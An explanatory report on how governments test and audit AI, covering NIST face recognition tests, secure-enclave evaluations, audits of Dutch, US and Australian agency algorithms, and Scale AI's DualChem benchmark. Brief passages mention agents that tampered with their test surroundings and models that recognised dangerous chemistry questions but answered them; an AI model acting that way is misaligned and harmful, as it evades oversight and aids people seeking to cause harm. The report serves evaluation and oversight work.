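A company sends NIST an algorithm, which may be a prototype rather than a product on sale. NIST runs it on photographs the government already holds. For a large study in 2019, these came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and NIST used no pictures from social media or surveillance cameras. The companies were therefore unlikely to have trained on the test photographs.

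The algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists, and scores how similar they are. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system treats the two photographs as showing the same person. It can wrongly match photographs of different people, which is a false positive, or fail to match photographs of the same person, which is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

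Suppose an airport gate's threshold is set so that the gate wrongly accepts 1 impostor in 10,000, or 100 in a million attempts. If the error rate is ten times as high for one group, the gate accepts 1,000 in a million attempts by impostors from that group. The airport could raise the threshold to stop them, but the gate would then turn away more genuine travellers from every group. Using a different threshold for each group is difficult because the gate usually can't adjust to the person in front of the camera.

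Searching a list is harder than checking one person's identity, because every name on the list is another chance for a mistake. Suppose police compare a passer-by with a watch list of 1,000 people, at the same false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per comparison. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. At ten times that rate, the chance is about 63%. Some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so NIST's *FRTE Demographics* advises measuring their errors in actual searches.

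NIST can't rank the algorithms by comparing their raw scores, because each company scores similarity on its own scale. One may run from 0 to 1 and another from 300 to 10,000, and neither gives the probability of a match. For checks of one photograph against another, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that all of them make false positives at the same overall rate, and then compares how often they reject the right person. For searches, it publishes two rankings. One is for automated uses such as boarding aircraft, where false positives must be rare. The other is for police investigations, where the algorithm uses no threshold and lists the most similar faces for a person to judge.

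A company's rank also depends on the type of photographs used in the test. In January 2026 an Entrust algorithm ranked 178th in one category, where its predecessor had ranked 289th, and 131st in another, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. A buyer should therefore look at the category closest to its own cameras and customers, which may not be the one the company advertises.

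Even the right test category covers only the algorithm. The US Federal Trade Commission found that a face recognition system used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had produced thousands of false positives, and it banned the chain from using the technology for five years. Poor cameras or a badly kept watch list can cause such errors even when the algorithm is excellent. NIST's researchers advise system owners to test their algorithm on their own images.

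### Differences between groups of people

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured how much error rates varied with the demographics of the people photographed. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, a majority of the industry, on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The records included each person's age and sex, and either race or country of birth.

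False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, these rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. They were higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three, and the pattern changed with photograph quality.

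Grother and colleagues used one threshold for everybody, as real systems do. Most academic studies had adjusted the threshold so that each group had the same false positive rate, which hid the largest differences between groups.

Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, and some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable differences in false positives. Grother suggested that more varied training photographs might reduce the differences, but the study didn't examine their causes. Most search algorithms had higher false positive rates for African American women in FBI mugshots, and in police work such an error could lead to a false accusation.

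These figures describe software from 2019. NIST still publishes group differences for each algorithm, and *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, explains how to read them. The current search test covers men and women from four regions and compares about 860,000 good-quality photographs with a gallery of about 730,000 taken at the border. NIST highlights one case in which the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women, and another in which the rate for West African women was 19 times as high. It also highlights an algorithm for which no group's rate was more than three times that for Eastern European women.

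These differences depend partly on who is in the gallery, which contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. An algorithm is most likely to confuse a woman with others from her own region. Roughly correcting for the group sizes reduces the 200-fold difference to about 60-fold and increases the 19-fold difference to about 50-fold. Some algorithms on NIST's list therefore still have differences as large as those of 2019, while others have very small ones, and a police force could buy either kind if it doesn't check the table.

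### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) applies the same method to models that take in images and text and answer in text. NIST (2026) invites two kinds of participant in its road map for the programme. Data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can get and a useful task to perform on it. Model providers submit models and learn how those models compare with others. Anyone who accepts the rules may take part, and NIST publishes the results under each model's name.

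A hospital with scans it can't publish could use the programme to find out which model reads them best without building its own test. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the data and models it receives as "controlled unclassified information", a category for material that is sensitive but not classified. If a data provider also makes models, NIST will have to keep those models out of the ranking on that provider's dataset, because the provider has seen the answers.

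The programme began with three tests. In August 2026 NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one model, "Example Model 1", which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes as an open-source model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better. The last column gives the score of a model that ignores the images and always gives the same cautious answer.

| Test | Task | Trials | Example model | Ignoring the images |
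|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Decide whether a measurement shows no quantum dot, one or two | 641 | 0.27 | 0.22 or less |
| Genomics | Decide whether a list of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Quantum dots are tiny structures that trap single electrons, and experts have to tune them largely by trial and error. The model gives a probability for each of the three possible states, and its score is the average squared difference from the correct probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always gives each state a probability of one third scores at most ((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²)/3, or about 0.22. The example model did worse than that, scoring 0.27, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 0.30.

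It did no better in genomics, where the score is the average of two error rates and tossing a coin would give 0.50. NIST (2026) deliberately chose difficult parts of the genome, so the model may still be useful for other work on genes, but a laboratory shouldn't let it check variants unsupervised.

The public safety score looks excellent but is hard to interpret. In its specification for the test, NIST (2026) assumes that 1% of cases are real emergencies and makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a missed emergency. The final score is then

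miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

where 1,980 is 20 × 0.99/0.01. By this formula, a model that missed 99% of emergencies and never raised a false alarm would score 0.99. A model that caught every emergency but raised two false alarms would score at least 1.3, which is worse. No emergency service would want that, so the weights may be a mistake in the document. If NIST did use the formula as published, the example model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of emergencies. The videos were also scripted, and real emergencies may look different.

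NIST warns that results on these tasks may not carry over to new data. It plans to expand the testing in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, but will accept very few models in the first phase. One unnamed model's scores on three tests show that the tests are hard enough to expose a weak model, which many public benchmarks no longer are. The scores can't help anyone choose between products.

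### Keeping the questions and the model secret

Developers usually won't risk sending a frontier model to NIST, so testers have to send their questions to computers they don't control. CAISI had to do this even with its private PortBench tasks when it compared American models with GLM-5.2.

Developers can promise not to record the questions, and Trask and colleagues write that such promises have long kept test material confidential. They worry mainly that questions will accidentally get into a later model's training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods do too little to protect evaluators' secrets in particular.

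In March 2026, CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined to address this problem. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner share work and resources. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to use PySyft, OpenMined's free software, for tests in which the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential, though it doesn't report any tests. One aim is to measure how much AI raises workers' productivity, which requires data that employers may not want to share.

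Other organisations have tried the software with secure enclaves. UK AISI and Anthropic rehearsed the process in 2024 with an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of public biology data. In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without showing them the model or seeing their questions. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, used questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons that no model had been given before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content.

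An enclave depends on a chip with a secret key built in by its manufacturer. The chip encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Before uploading anything, the developer and the evaluator each check that this fingerprint matches the one they expect. If it does, the developer uploads the encrypted model and the evaluator uploads the encrypted questions.

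Each side also has to approve the code that the other wants to run, which may contain trade secrets. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its own code, and a companion tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

### What each side still has to trust

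This design assumes that the chip's manufacturer and the owner of the computer won't work together to break it. In the Gemini trial, Google owned both the model and the computers, and its own service signed and checked the fingerprint. The engineers also couldn't rewrite all of Google's code to use only approved functions, so the evaluators had to accept some code that they could neither read nor check automatically. AVERI went ahead with the trial knowing about these limitations.

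Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or OpenMined, report these weaknesses themselves. The arrangement probably protected the questions well against an accidental leak, but less well against a company determined to read them.

The evaluators also have to trust that the model they tested is the one the company sells, because a fingerprint can only prove that the software hasn't changed. The face recognition evaluation has this problem too, since companies can submit prototypes. The developer has to trust that the secret questions are fair and the marking is correct, because it can't challenge a wrong answer in a test it has never seen.

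### Why frontier models are harder to submit

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is small enough to run on a single specialised processor. The largest models need many processors, and every connection between those processors needs protection. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, warns in its account of the 2024 rehearsal that the timing of messages between processors might reveal something about how the model works, even if the messages are encrypted.

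That tiny test took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, nearly all of it spent on preparation and approval. The transfer and computation took just over one minute. This is manageable for a fixed set of questions, but testers looking for a frontier model's best performance keep changing their prompts and software, and 50 changes at 28 minutes each would take more than 23 hours. Legal agreements take even longer. Testers with only a week's access before a release might spend much of it getting permission.

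Face recognition is also much simpler to test. The algorithm does one job, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and its answer is either right or wrong. A frontier model's score depends heavily on its prompts, tools and computing budget, so an agency that received the model on a disk would still need the developer's advice to get its best performance. Agents may also need the internet, but an enclave protects its contents by blocking unapproved connections. Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could one day make hacking tests safer, because an agent that tampered with its surroundings would change the fingerprint and halt the test. Nobody has yet tried this on an agent like those that misbehaved in July.

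Intelligence agencies have the most to gain from the method because their questions are classified, but they are also the least likely to do what AVERI did and put secret questions on a developer's own computers, alongside code they can't inspect.

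## How public auditors and buyers examine the AI that government uses

National audit offices usually have a legal right to the records of the public bodies they examine, so unlike UK AISI and CAISI, they don't depend on voluntary cooperation. They assess both the software, which may be a language model or a short list of rules for calculating housing benefit, and how the agency manages it. They report to the legislature, which can ask ministers to explain the findings, but they generally can't order an agency to switch a system off.

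### The questions auditors ask

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a framework for auditing AI in June 2021. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), GAO developed the framework at a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profits, so companies had some say in what auditors would later ask their customers. The framework has four principles, which GAO summarises on its *Artificial intelligence* page. The last column gives examples of questions an auditor might ask when applying them.

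| Principle | What the agency should do | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Set up processes to manage, operate and oversee the system | Who can stop the system if it goes wrong? |
| Data | Make sure the data are accurate, reliable and representative | Where did the data come from, and who is missing from them? |
| Performance | Produce results that fit the programme's objectives | How does the agency know that the system is helping? |
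| Monitoring | Keep the system reliable and relevant over time | Would anyone notice if its accuracy fell next year? |

The framework also lists procedures for auditors to follow and evidence to collect, according to *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability* in the INTOSAI Journal, a magazine for public auditors. The framework covers problems that appear only after a system is in use. One is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the world no longer resembles the data it learned from. Another arises when an agency uses a system for a new task. For example, a model that finds errors in small firms' tax returns may do badly on large firms' returns, even with the same code.

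In a February 2024 audit, GAO used the framework to check 11 practices for a Department of Homeland Security tool that looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats. The department had fully carried out four practices and partly carried out five. It had not carried out the other two, documenting where the tool's data came from and assessing whether the data were reliable. GAO also found that one of the two cybersecurity systems in the department's public list of AI uses wasn't AI.

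The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom jointly wrote a more technical guide. It covers machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a person wrote. The German audit office's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes the guide as the first internationally agreed one of its kind. Public auditors previously had little to work from, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*.

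The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* describes the problems it is meant to catch. Developers often concentrate on improving a numerical score and neglect the law, transparency or fairness. Officials who commission a model may not explain what they need. Agencies without their own experts hire consultants or buy finished products that they don't fully understand, and many are unsure how they may use personal data.

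The guide's audit catalogue follows a model from planning to daily use. Auditors first ask who is responsible for the project and what it is for. They then ask where the data came from, why the developers chose this kind of model over a simpler one, whether it works as well on new data as on its training data, and whether it treats different groups fairly. Once the model is in use, they ask who monitors its results and who decides when to retrain it.

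### An audit of nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit followed most of these steps in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It describes its method in the full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), published under the Court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer.

To choose what to audit, the Court looked for algorithms that had large effects on people or businesses and that agencies seemed most likely to be using badly. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex software. Because it picked risky cases, it warns readers not to apply the results to the whole government.

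The audit covered only algorithms in current use, which ruled out some of the initial selections. One was a model that the benefits office had used to select applications for manual checks. The office stopped using it in July 2020, and the data protection authority found its use of applicants' nationality discriminatory. An audit limited to current systems can't hold anyone to account for a system that an agency has just abandoned, though in this case the data protection authority had already done so.

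The Court then turned to its criteria, which it had written in 2021 because the government had no basic requirements for algorithms. It based them on existing laws and standards and consulted many government bodies. They include 8 questions on governance, 24 on the model and its data, and 15 on privacy, as well as questions about who can access or change the system and whether it has backups. All of these areas also cover ethical principles such as fairness. The questions range from broad ones, such as whether the data contain unwanted bias, to narrow ones, such as whether staff lose their access when they leave.

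For each risk, the auditors asked the agency to explain what it had done and supply documents to prove it. They also interviewed staff and inspected the models. They then rated each of the agency's controls (its measures for limiting a risk) as effective, partly effective or ineffective. If a control was ineffective, they considered the remaining risk high unless the context or another measure reduced it. At least two people made each assessment before the team discussed it. The agency could then comment and send more documents, after which the auditors assessed the controls again. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important point.

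| What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|
| Matches traffic fines to addresses | Passed |
| Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Alerts councils to possible errors in welfare payments | Passed |
| Assesses businesses' claims for Covid support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Assesses claims for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Assesses claims for the state pension | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
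| Checks passport photos | Failed on several subjects |
| Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several subjects |
| Searches for existing records of foreign nationals | Failed on several subjects |

The three that passed were all technically simple. All six that failed had weak IT controls, and their agencies couldn't show that only staff who needed access had it. These weaknesses have little to do with AI, and the Court had found similar ones across government for years. But the consequences could be serious, because the system that handles housing benefit and three other benefits pays out €15.8 billion a year to 5.7 million households.

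The Court judged how well agencies controlled their risks, largely from documents, so an agency could do badly because it had kept poor records. The six failures therefore don't show that the algorithms gave wrong answers. The justice minister made this complaint on behalf of the police in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a list of questions from the lower house of parliament with the government's answers. The auditors had rated 23 of the police's controls effective, and she said most of the others were measures that the police had taken but not recorded well enough. The complaint is reasonable, but neither an auditor nor the next person to run the system can tell an unrecorded check from one that nobody carried out.

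### Testing the model itself

The Court's method left out the most demanding step, running an algorithm on a large set of cases and comparing the results. Most of the agencies hadn't checked for bias either, so the Court could only report that it couldn't rule bias out.

An example with invented numbers shows what such a test could add. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims that may contain errors, and officials check those claims by hand. An auditor runs the model on 10,000 old claims from each of two groups. The model flags 500 claims from group A and 1,000 from group B. The officials' records show that 250 of the flagged claims in each group contained errors, so the model caused 250 needless checks in group A and 750 in group B.

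The office might reply that group B makes more mistakes. To check, the auditor has officials review 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged claims from each group. They find errors in 2% of group A's and 1% of group B's. At those rates, the model missed about 190 errors among all of group A's unflagged claims and 90 among group B's. Including the errors it caught, group A had about 440 errors and group B about 340. The model therefore flagged group B more often even though that group made fewer mistakes.

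An auditor who looks only at flagged claims can't discover this, so the random sample is needed even though it is the expensive part. Old records also reflect where officials chose to look. The Court gives the example of an office that once pursued people who hid that they lived with a partner. A model trained on its records will get good at finding this kind of fraud. If women commit it more often than men, the model will send more women for checks and officials will find more violations among them. The new records will then seem to confirm that women need more checking.

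### The passport photo algorithm

The passport photo check was one of the two technically complex algorithms in the audit. It belongs to the National Office for Identity Data, and local officials use it when someone applies for a passport or identity card. The official looks at the photo first. The software then checks whether the head is the right size and centred and whether the eyes are level, partly by detecting contrasts between pixels. The official makes the decision and can ignore the software's advice.

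The algorithm failed in all four areas of the Court's criteria, even though this use of software seems harmless and the algorithm doesn't try to identify anyone.

The office had hired an outside supplier to develop and run the algorithm, but the contract had no clear terms covering the algorithm, so the office couldn't check whether the software still worked as intended.

The office didn't know which features of a photo the software used. The Court pointed out that the software might reject photos of people of some nationalities more often than others, though the Court had no evidence that this was happening. The government later insisted that the software measured only features unrelated to who the person was. But software that depends on contrast could plausibly work less well for some skin tones or hairstyles, and nobody had shown that this software didn't.

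The office had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of how a system uses personal data, how that could harm the people concerned, and how the organisation will limit the risk. European law requires one when the privacy risks are high. The supplier also managed the office's IT controls, and the office could not show that they worked.

The office could have looked for bias without seeing any code, by comparing how often officials overruled the software for different groups. When an official accepts a photo that the software advised against, the government's systems keep the photo and the official's reason for 16 years. If officials had overruled the software for 100 of every 10,000 photos of people born in one region and 300 of every 10,000 photos of people born in another, that would be a good reason to investigate. The comparison would miss the people bias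 would harm most, those whose photos the official wrongly rejected on the software's advice. But it would cost little and would not need the supplier's permission.

### Replies and follow-up

The Court published its report on 18 May 2022 and sent it to both houses of parliament. The minister in charge of digital policy thanked the auditors and promised to deal with the shortcomings. She also asked the departments' own information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six failed algorithms in the meantime. They concluded that it was, and all six stayed in use.

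The Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), the interior ministry's formal reply, gives the agencies' reasons. The passport office feared that travellers with unsuitable photos would have trouble at borders if it switched the software off. It had received no complaints, although an applicant whose photo fails probably wouldn't know that software was involved. By then it had completed its privacy assessment and had a new procedure under which the supplier could not change the algorithm without the office's knowledge.

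Other agencies disputed the criteria. The pension office said they suited algorithms that learn, while its own simply followed rules. The police said the Court had applied the wrong privacy law, and that their crime forecasts concerned neighbourhoods and had no consequences for individuals. The claim about individuals is weak, because residents notice when the police patrol their neighbourhood more often. The government had a better answer on bias, which was that the forecasts rely mainly on crimes the public reports, so they are less likely to reflect where the police have chosen to look. That is probably true for burglary but less convincing for drug dealing, which the system also forecasts and which police often discover themselves.

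A separate justice inspectorate had examined the police software's code in 2021 and found it clear and easy to follow. A year later, the Court found no checks for bias. These findings can both be right because well-written code can still produce unfair forecasts from unfair data.

The Court called the replies from the police and the migration department worrying. It had no power to do more than say so, but a committee of the lower house followed up on its report by sending the government detailed questions. In October 2022 the government answered that the police were looking for further measures on every point. The government also promised an impact analysis of the migration department's search tool. In a letter about its 2025 audit, the Court said it was examining algorithms at the police again, and at Customs.

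The passport software was still in use in June 2024, according to *Checking proportions of passport photo for a travel document*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the government's public list of its algorithms. The entry's space for an impact assessment was blank. The office had carried one out two years earlier, so this may only be poor record-keeping, but members of the public consulting the register wouldn't know the assessment had been done.

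The Netherlands had further problems with algorithms. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors criticised the unit that assesses whether prisoners are likely to reoffend, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

### Finding out what government uses

An in-depth audit of nine algorithms leaves hundreds of others unexamined. For its next study, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations to list all their AI systems. They reported 433, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended. The status of the other five was unknown.

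For 35% of the systems in use, or about 42, the organisation didn't know whether the system was performing as expected. Sometimes nobody had set a goal to judge it by. Organisations were more positive about the systems they had stopped using. They said that 82 of these 141 systems had performed as well as expected or better, and that some had ended for lack of staff or money to develop them.

According to the Court's English summary, organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half their systems. The Algemene Rekenkamer's full report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, gives slightly less damning figures: 28% of systems had no risk assessment, and for another 26% it was unknown whether one existed. Neither finding would satisfy an auditor, but organisations may be able to resolve the unknown cases by searching their files.

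The organisations reported all these figures themselves, and the Court found that they had a reason to play down the risks. The EU's AI Act sets extra conditions for high-risk systems, so an organisation saves itself work by calling a system low-risk. The organisations put most of their systems in the lowest category. Only 5% of all the systems were in the public register, so journalists and citizens have little chance of challenging the organisations' judgement.

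American agencies are also adding AI systems quickly. In July 2025 GAO reported that the number of AI uses in 11 federal agencies' inventories had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Uses of generative AI, which includes language models, had risen from 32 to 282. These too are the agencies' own counts, and the Department of Homeland Security's mistake about what was AI is a reason for some caution, but such errors are unlikely to explain a ninefold rise. GAO reviewed how agencies used and managed the technology but did not test the models, so its figures can't show how many of the 282 uses worked.

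### The Australian tax office

The Australian National Audit Office examined one agency in more detail in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). The tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024, all built by its own staff. Some flag tax returns that may be wrong, and none makes a fully automated decision.

The auditors studied the 14 newest models and a group of models that assess claims for work expenses. They read internal documents and emails, interviewed officials, watched demonstrations of the systems, analysed some of the models and considered comments from the public. The audit cost about A$893,000. At that price, an audit office can't examine every agency that uses AI. The Australian National Audit Office counted 56 such agencies in 2024, up from 27 a year earlier.

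The audit concluded that the tax office's arrangements were "partly effective". The tax office required an ethics assessment for each model but had not completed one for 32 of its 43 models (74%). It had no evidence that it continuously monitored the performance of any of its 14 newest models. For the work expenses models, staff had considered two possible kinds of bias but couldn't show that they had considered whether the data were suitable.

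The tax office built the models itself, so it couldn't blame any of these problems on a supplier's secrecy. It also had a policy that it didn't follow. It agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations, but its record on deadlines is not encouraging. It had planned to finish its AI policy and risk guidance in 2024 but postponed them to December 2025. Its system for monitoring all its models was due in December 2026, more than two years after the auditors counted them.

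The audit also shows that the definition of AI affects which systems auditors examine. The tax office doesn't count software that follows fixed rules, so the 43 models included none. The Dutch auditors deliberately included such software because a simple rule can do as much harm as a complex model when an agency applies it to millions of people.

Like the Dutch Court, the Australian auditors mostly examined how the agency managed its models. The Auditor-General wrote that her office would need new skills and more money to test in depth how AI tools work. Until the office has both, an agency with tidy records but a bad model could get a better audit result than it should.

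### When the supplier holds the code

The Dutch passport office had less information than the Australian tax office because a supplier held the missing information. The passport office had signed a contract that gave it no clear right to know how the software worked. The Court doesn't report that the supplier claimed a trade secret.

Trade secrets make the problem harder. The auditor can read the contract, the complaints and anything else in the agency's files. But if the agency never received the code, the training data or the supplier's test results, the auditor cannot find out how the system makes its decisions unless the law or the contract also gives access to what the supplier holds.

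The auditor can still learn a good deal from outside, though secrecy hinders explaining and fixing a fault more than finding one. In the invented benefits example, the auditor needed only old claims, the model's answers and some officials to check them to show that one group faced three times as many needless checks as the other. But the auditor couldn't tell which piece of information about the claimants caused the difference, or whether the supplier could remove it without making the model worse.

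A supplier can also change the software without telling anyone. If an agency tests a model in January and the supplier replaces it in March, the January results describe a product the agency no longer uses.

The Dutch Court recommends that agencies agree on an algorithm's goals and risks when they buy it, and then keep checking that the supplier does what it promised. A contract could go further and include terms such as these:

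| Contract term | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Measurable targets for accuracy and reliability | The agency can show that the product has stopped working as promised |
| Notice before every change, with version numbers | The agency can test the new version before using it |
| A right to run tests and publish the results | The agency or an auditor can look for bias |
| Confidential access to code and training records for auditors | An auditor can trace a fault without revealing secrets to competitors |
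| Agency ownership of inputs, outputs and logs | The agency can reconstruct an old decision or change suppliers |

Relying on another organization need not be a problem, as one of the Dutch algorithms that passed shows. The agency that collects traffic fines uses data from the vehicle registration authority. The two have a written agreement on the quality of the service, and the agency regularly checks its availability and performance. But the migration department failed even though its supplier was the police's own IT service. Commercial secrecy wasn't an obstacle, but the department hadn't settled who was responsible for what.

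Better contracts will help least with frontier models. A developer is unlikely to open its training data to every agency that buys a subscription. Even if it did, an agency could not tell from the code or the data why the model gave a particular answer, because nobody programmed the answer in. The agency can learn more by testing the model on its own work. A small office with 50 users will also have little power to demand special terms, which is one reason for governments to buy centrally.

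### Checks before purchase and use

Audits usually happen after harm has occurred, so governments also require checks beforehand. In the United States, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. They are strictest for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A model that helps decide who receives disability benefits would normally qualify, unlike one that edits meeting minutes.

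The memorandum gave agencies a year to bring their high-impact systems up to its minimum requirements or stop using them. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in conditions close to real use and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and its cost. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system has to review it, and an official has to accept the remaining risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, make sure a person can intervene, and give people a way to appeal.

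These requirements would have caught much of what the Dutch and Australian auditors found. But the agency decides whether a system is high-impact, and it has the same reason as Dutch agencies to choose the easier category. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct important work. The officer must justify the waiver in writing and report it to the budget office.

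Under the memorandum, an agency that can't see a supplier's code, model or data must test the system another way, for instance by sending it questions and studying its answers, or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. The first method is safer, because the second lets the supplier see the test and run it, which gives up most of the protection that secret test data are supposed to provide.

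A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It directs agencies to settle who owns the data and what the supplier may do with them, and to avoid becoming dependent on one company. A test showing that a competitor's product is better is of little use to an agency that can't move its records to that product.

### Testing models for USAi

Few agencies have the staff to test language models well, and it would be wasteful for each agency to test the same ones. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs a platform, USAi, where federal employees can try models from different companies. When it launched USAi, GSA presented it as a way to find useful tools "prior to making procurement decisions".

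People who try a model for a week can tell whether they like it, but they may not notice its mistakes. On 18 March 2026, GSA and CAISI (now CAISSI) signed an agreement under which CAISI is to help GSA and other agencies develop ways to measure a model's performance, security and usefulness in federal employees' actual work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The two plan to write guidelines for testing systems before they go into use and to provide tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA adds that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on tests.

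Suppose an office that answers letters from veterans is choosing between two models. It could give both models 300 old letters and have experienced staff mark the replies without knowing which model wrote them, which would be far more useful than a public benchmark in graduate-level science. If one model gets 92% right and the other 89%, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the office couldn't be confident that the first model was better and might sensibly buy the cheaper one. It would also want to read the bad replies, because a wrong appeal deadline does more harm than a clumsy sentence.

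This is a more modest job for the centre than testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but it may affect more people. The centre also has a different kind of partner in GSA, whose stated goal is to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". GSA has worked with suppliers to shorten the time it takes to buy their products, so it may not welcome a slow test or a bad result. In its announcement, NIST set no pass mark and didn't say whether a model that did poorly would have to be removed from the platform.

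The tools for measuring performance after purchase may be the most useful part of the agreement. Companies now release new models every few months, so an agency that carefully tests one before signing a contract could be using its successor by the end of the year. If the office kept its 300 letters secret, it could test the new model on them in an afternoon, though its staff would still have to mark the replies.

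## What companies contribute besides access to their models

An office can build a test from its own old letters, but an agency testing models on dangerous chemistry needs hundreds of questions from experts and may have to get them from a company. Companies also lend agencies their engineers, comment on draft guidance, build tools and supply data. All of this help saves the government work and gives the companies some influence over what the government finds.

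### Scale AI's chemistry benchmark

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) it had signed with the American centre in February 2025. Scale mainly sells training data to AI developers, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The benchmark covers dual-use chemistry, which is knowledge that serves both honest and harmful purposes. A student and a poisoner might use the same words to ask how to purify a compound. Many older safety tests use openly malicious requests, which a careful criminal would avoid.

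*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes how Scale built the test. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote 600 questions on designing molecules, making and purifying them, checking the product and managing information. Reviewers with PhD-level expertise approved each question. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop, and experts from CAISSI and other agencies advised on the test's scope and question categories. Scale keeps the questions secret.

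Scale ran more than 30 models on the benchmark. They averaged about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. The benchmark has 600 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. That is small enough to distinguish the best models from the average, but not from models a point or two behind.

Scale also gave dual-use chemistry tasks to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. They scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help. The average model scored close to 48% by itself, so if the questions were similar, participants might have done as well by copying a model's answers. The result also doesn't show how much a model would help someone who has never studied chemistry, because all the participants had degrees in it.

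The models often identified a question's dangerous use but answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. When models rated how serious a question's risks were, their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts'. This is a concern for any developer that relies on its model to judge which chemistry questions are dangerous.

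Scale intends the benchmark for policymakers and purchasing teams, who would interpret the same score differently. The model that scored 67% is good at chemistry, which might persuade a university laboratory to buy it but worry a security agency.

The obvious objection to Scale's benchmark is that the company sells services to the developers whose models it tests. Its customers have included Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its founder (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Scale also sells a testing service and has named OpenAI and the Pentagon's AI office among its users. A government may therefore test Meta and its rivals with a benchmark written by a supplier that Meta partly owns.

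If the chemists who write Scale's benchmark questions also write training data, a customer that buys the data gets material that resembles the test, even if Scale leaks no questions. Scale also has a commercial reason to find that models need more testing, which might make its tests harsher.

Scale has answered the part of the objection that concerns Meta. Meta's stake carries no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Lennon and Levinson promised in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (2025) that Meta would not access Scale's internal systems or see other customers' confidential information. Scale's interim chief executive repeated in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had no "preferential access". OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale before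 the deal, and Google reportedly planned to leave, so Scale may now have fewer customers it would be tempted to please. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that government officials must analyse the results and make the policy decisions themselves.

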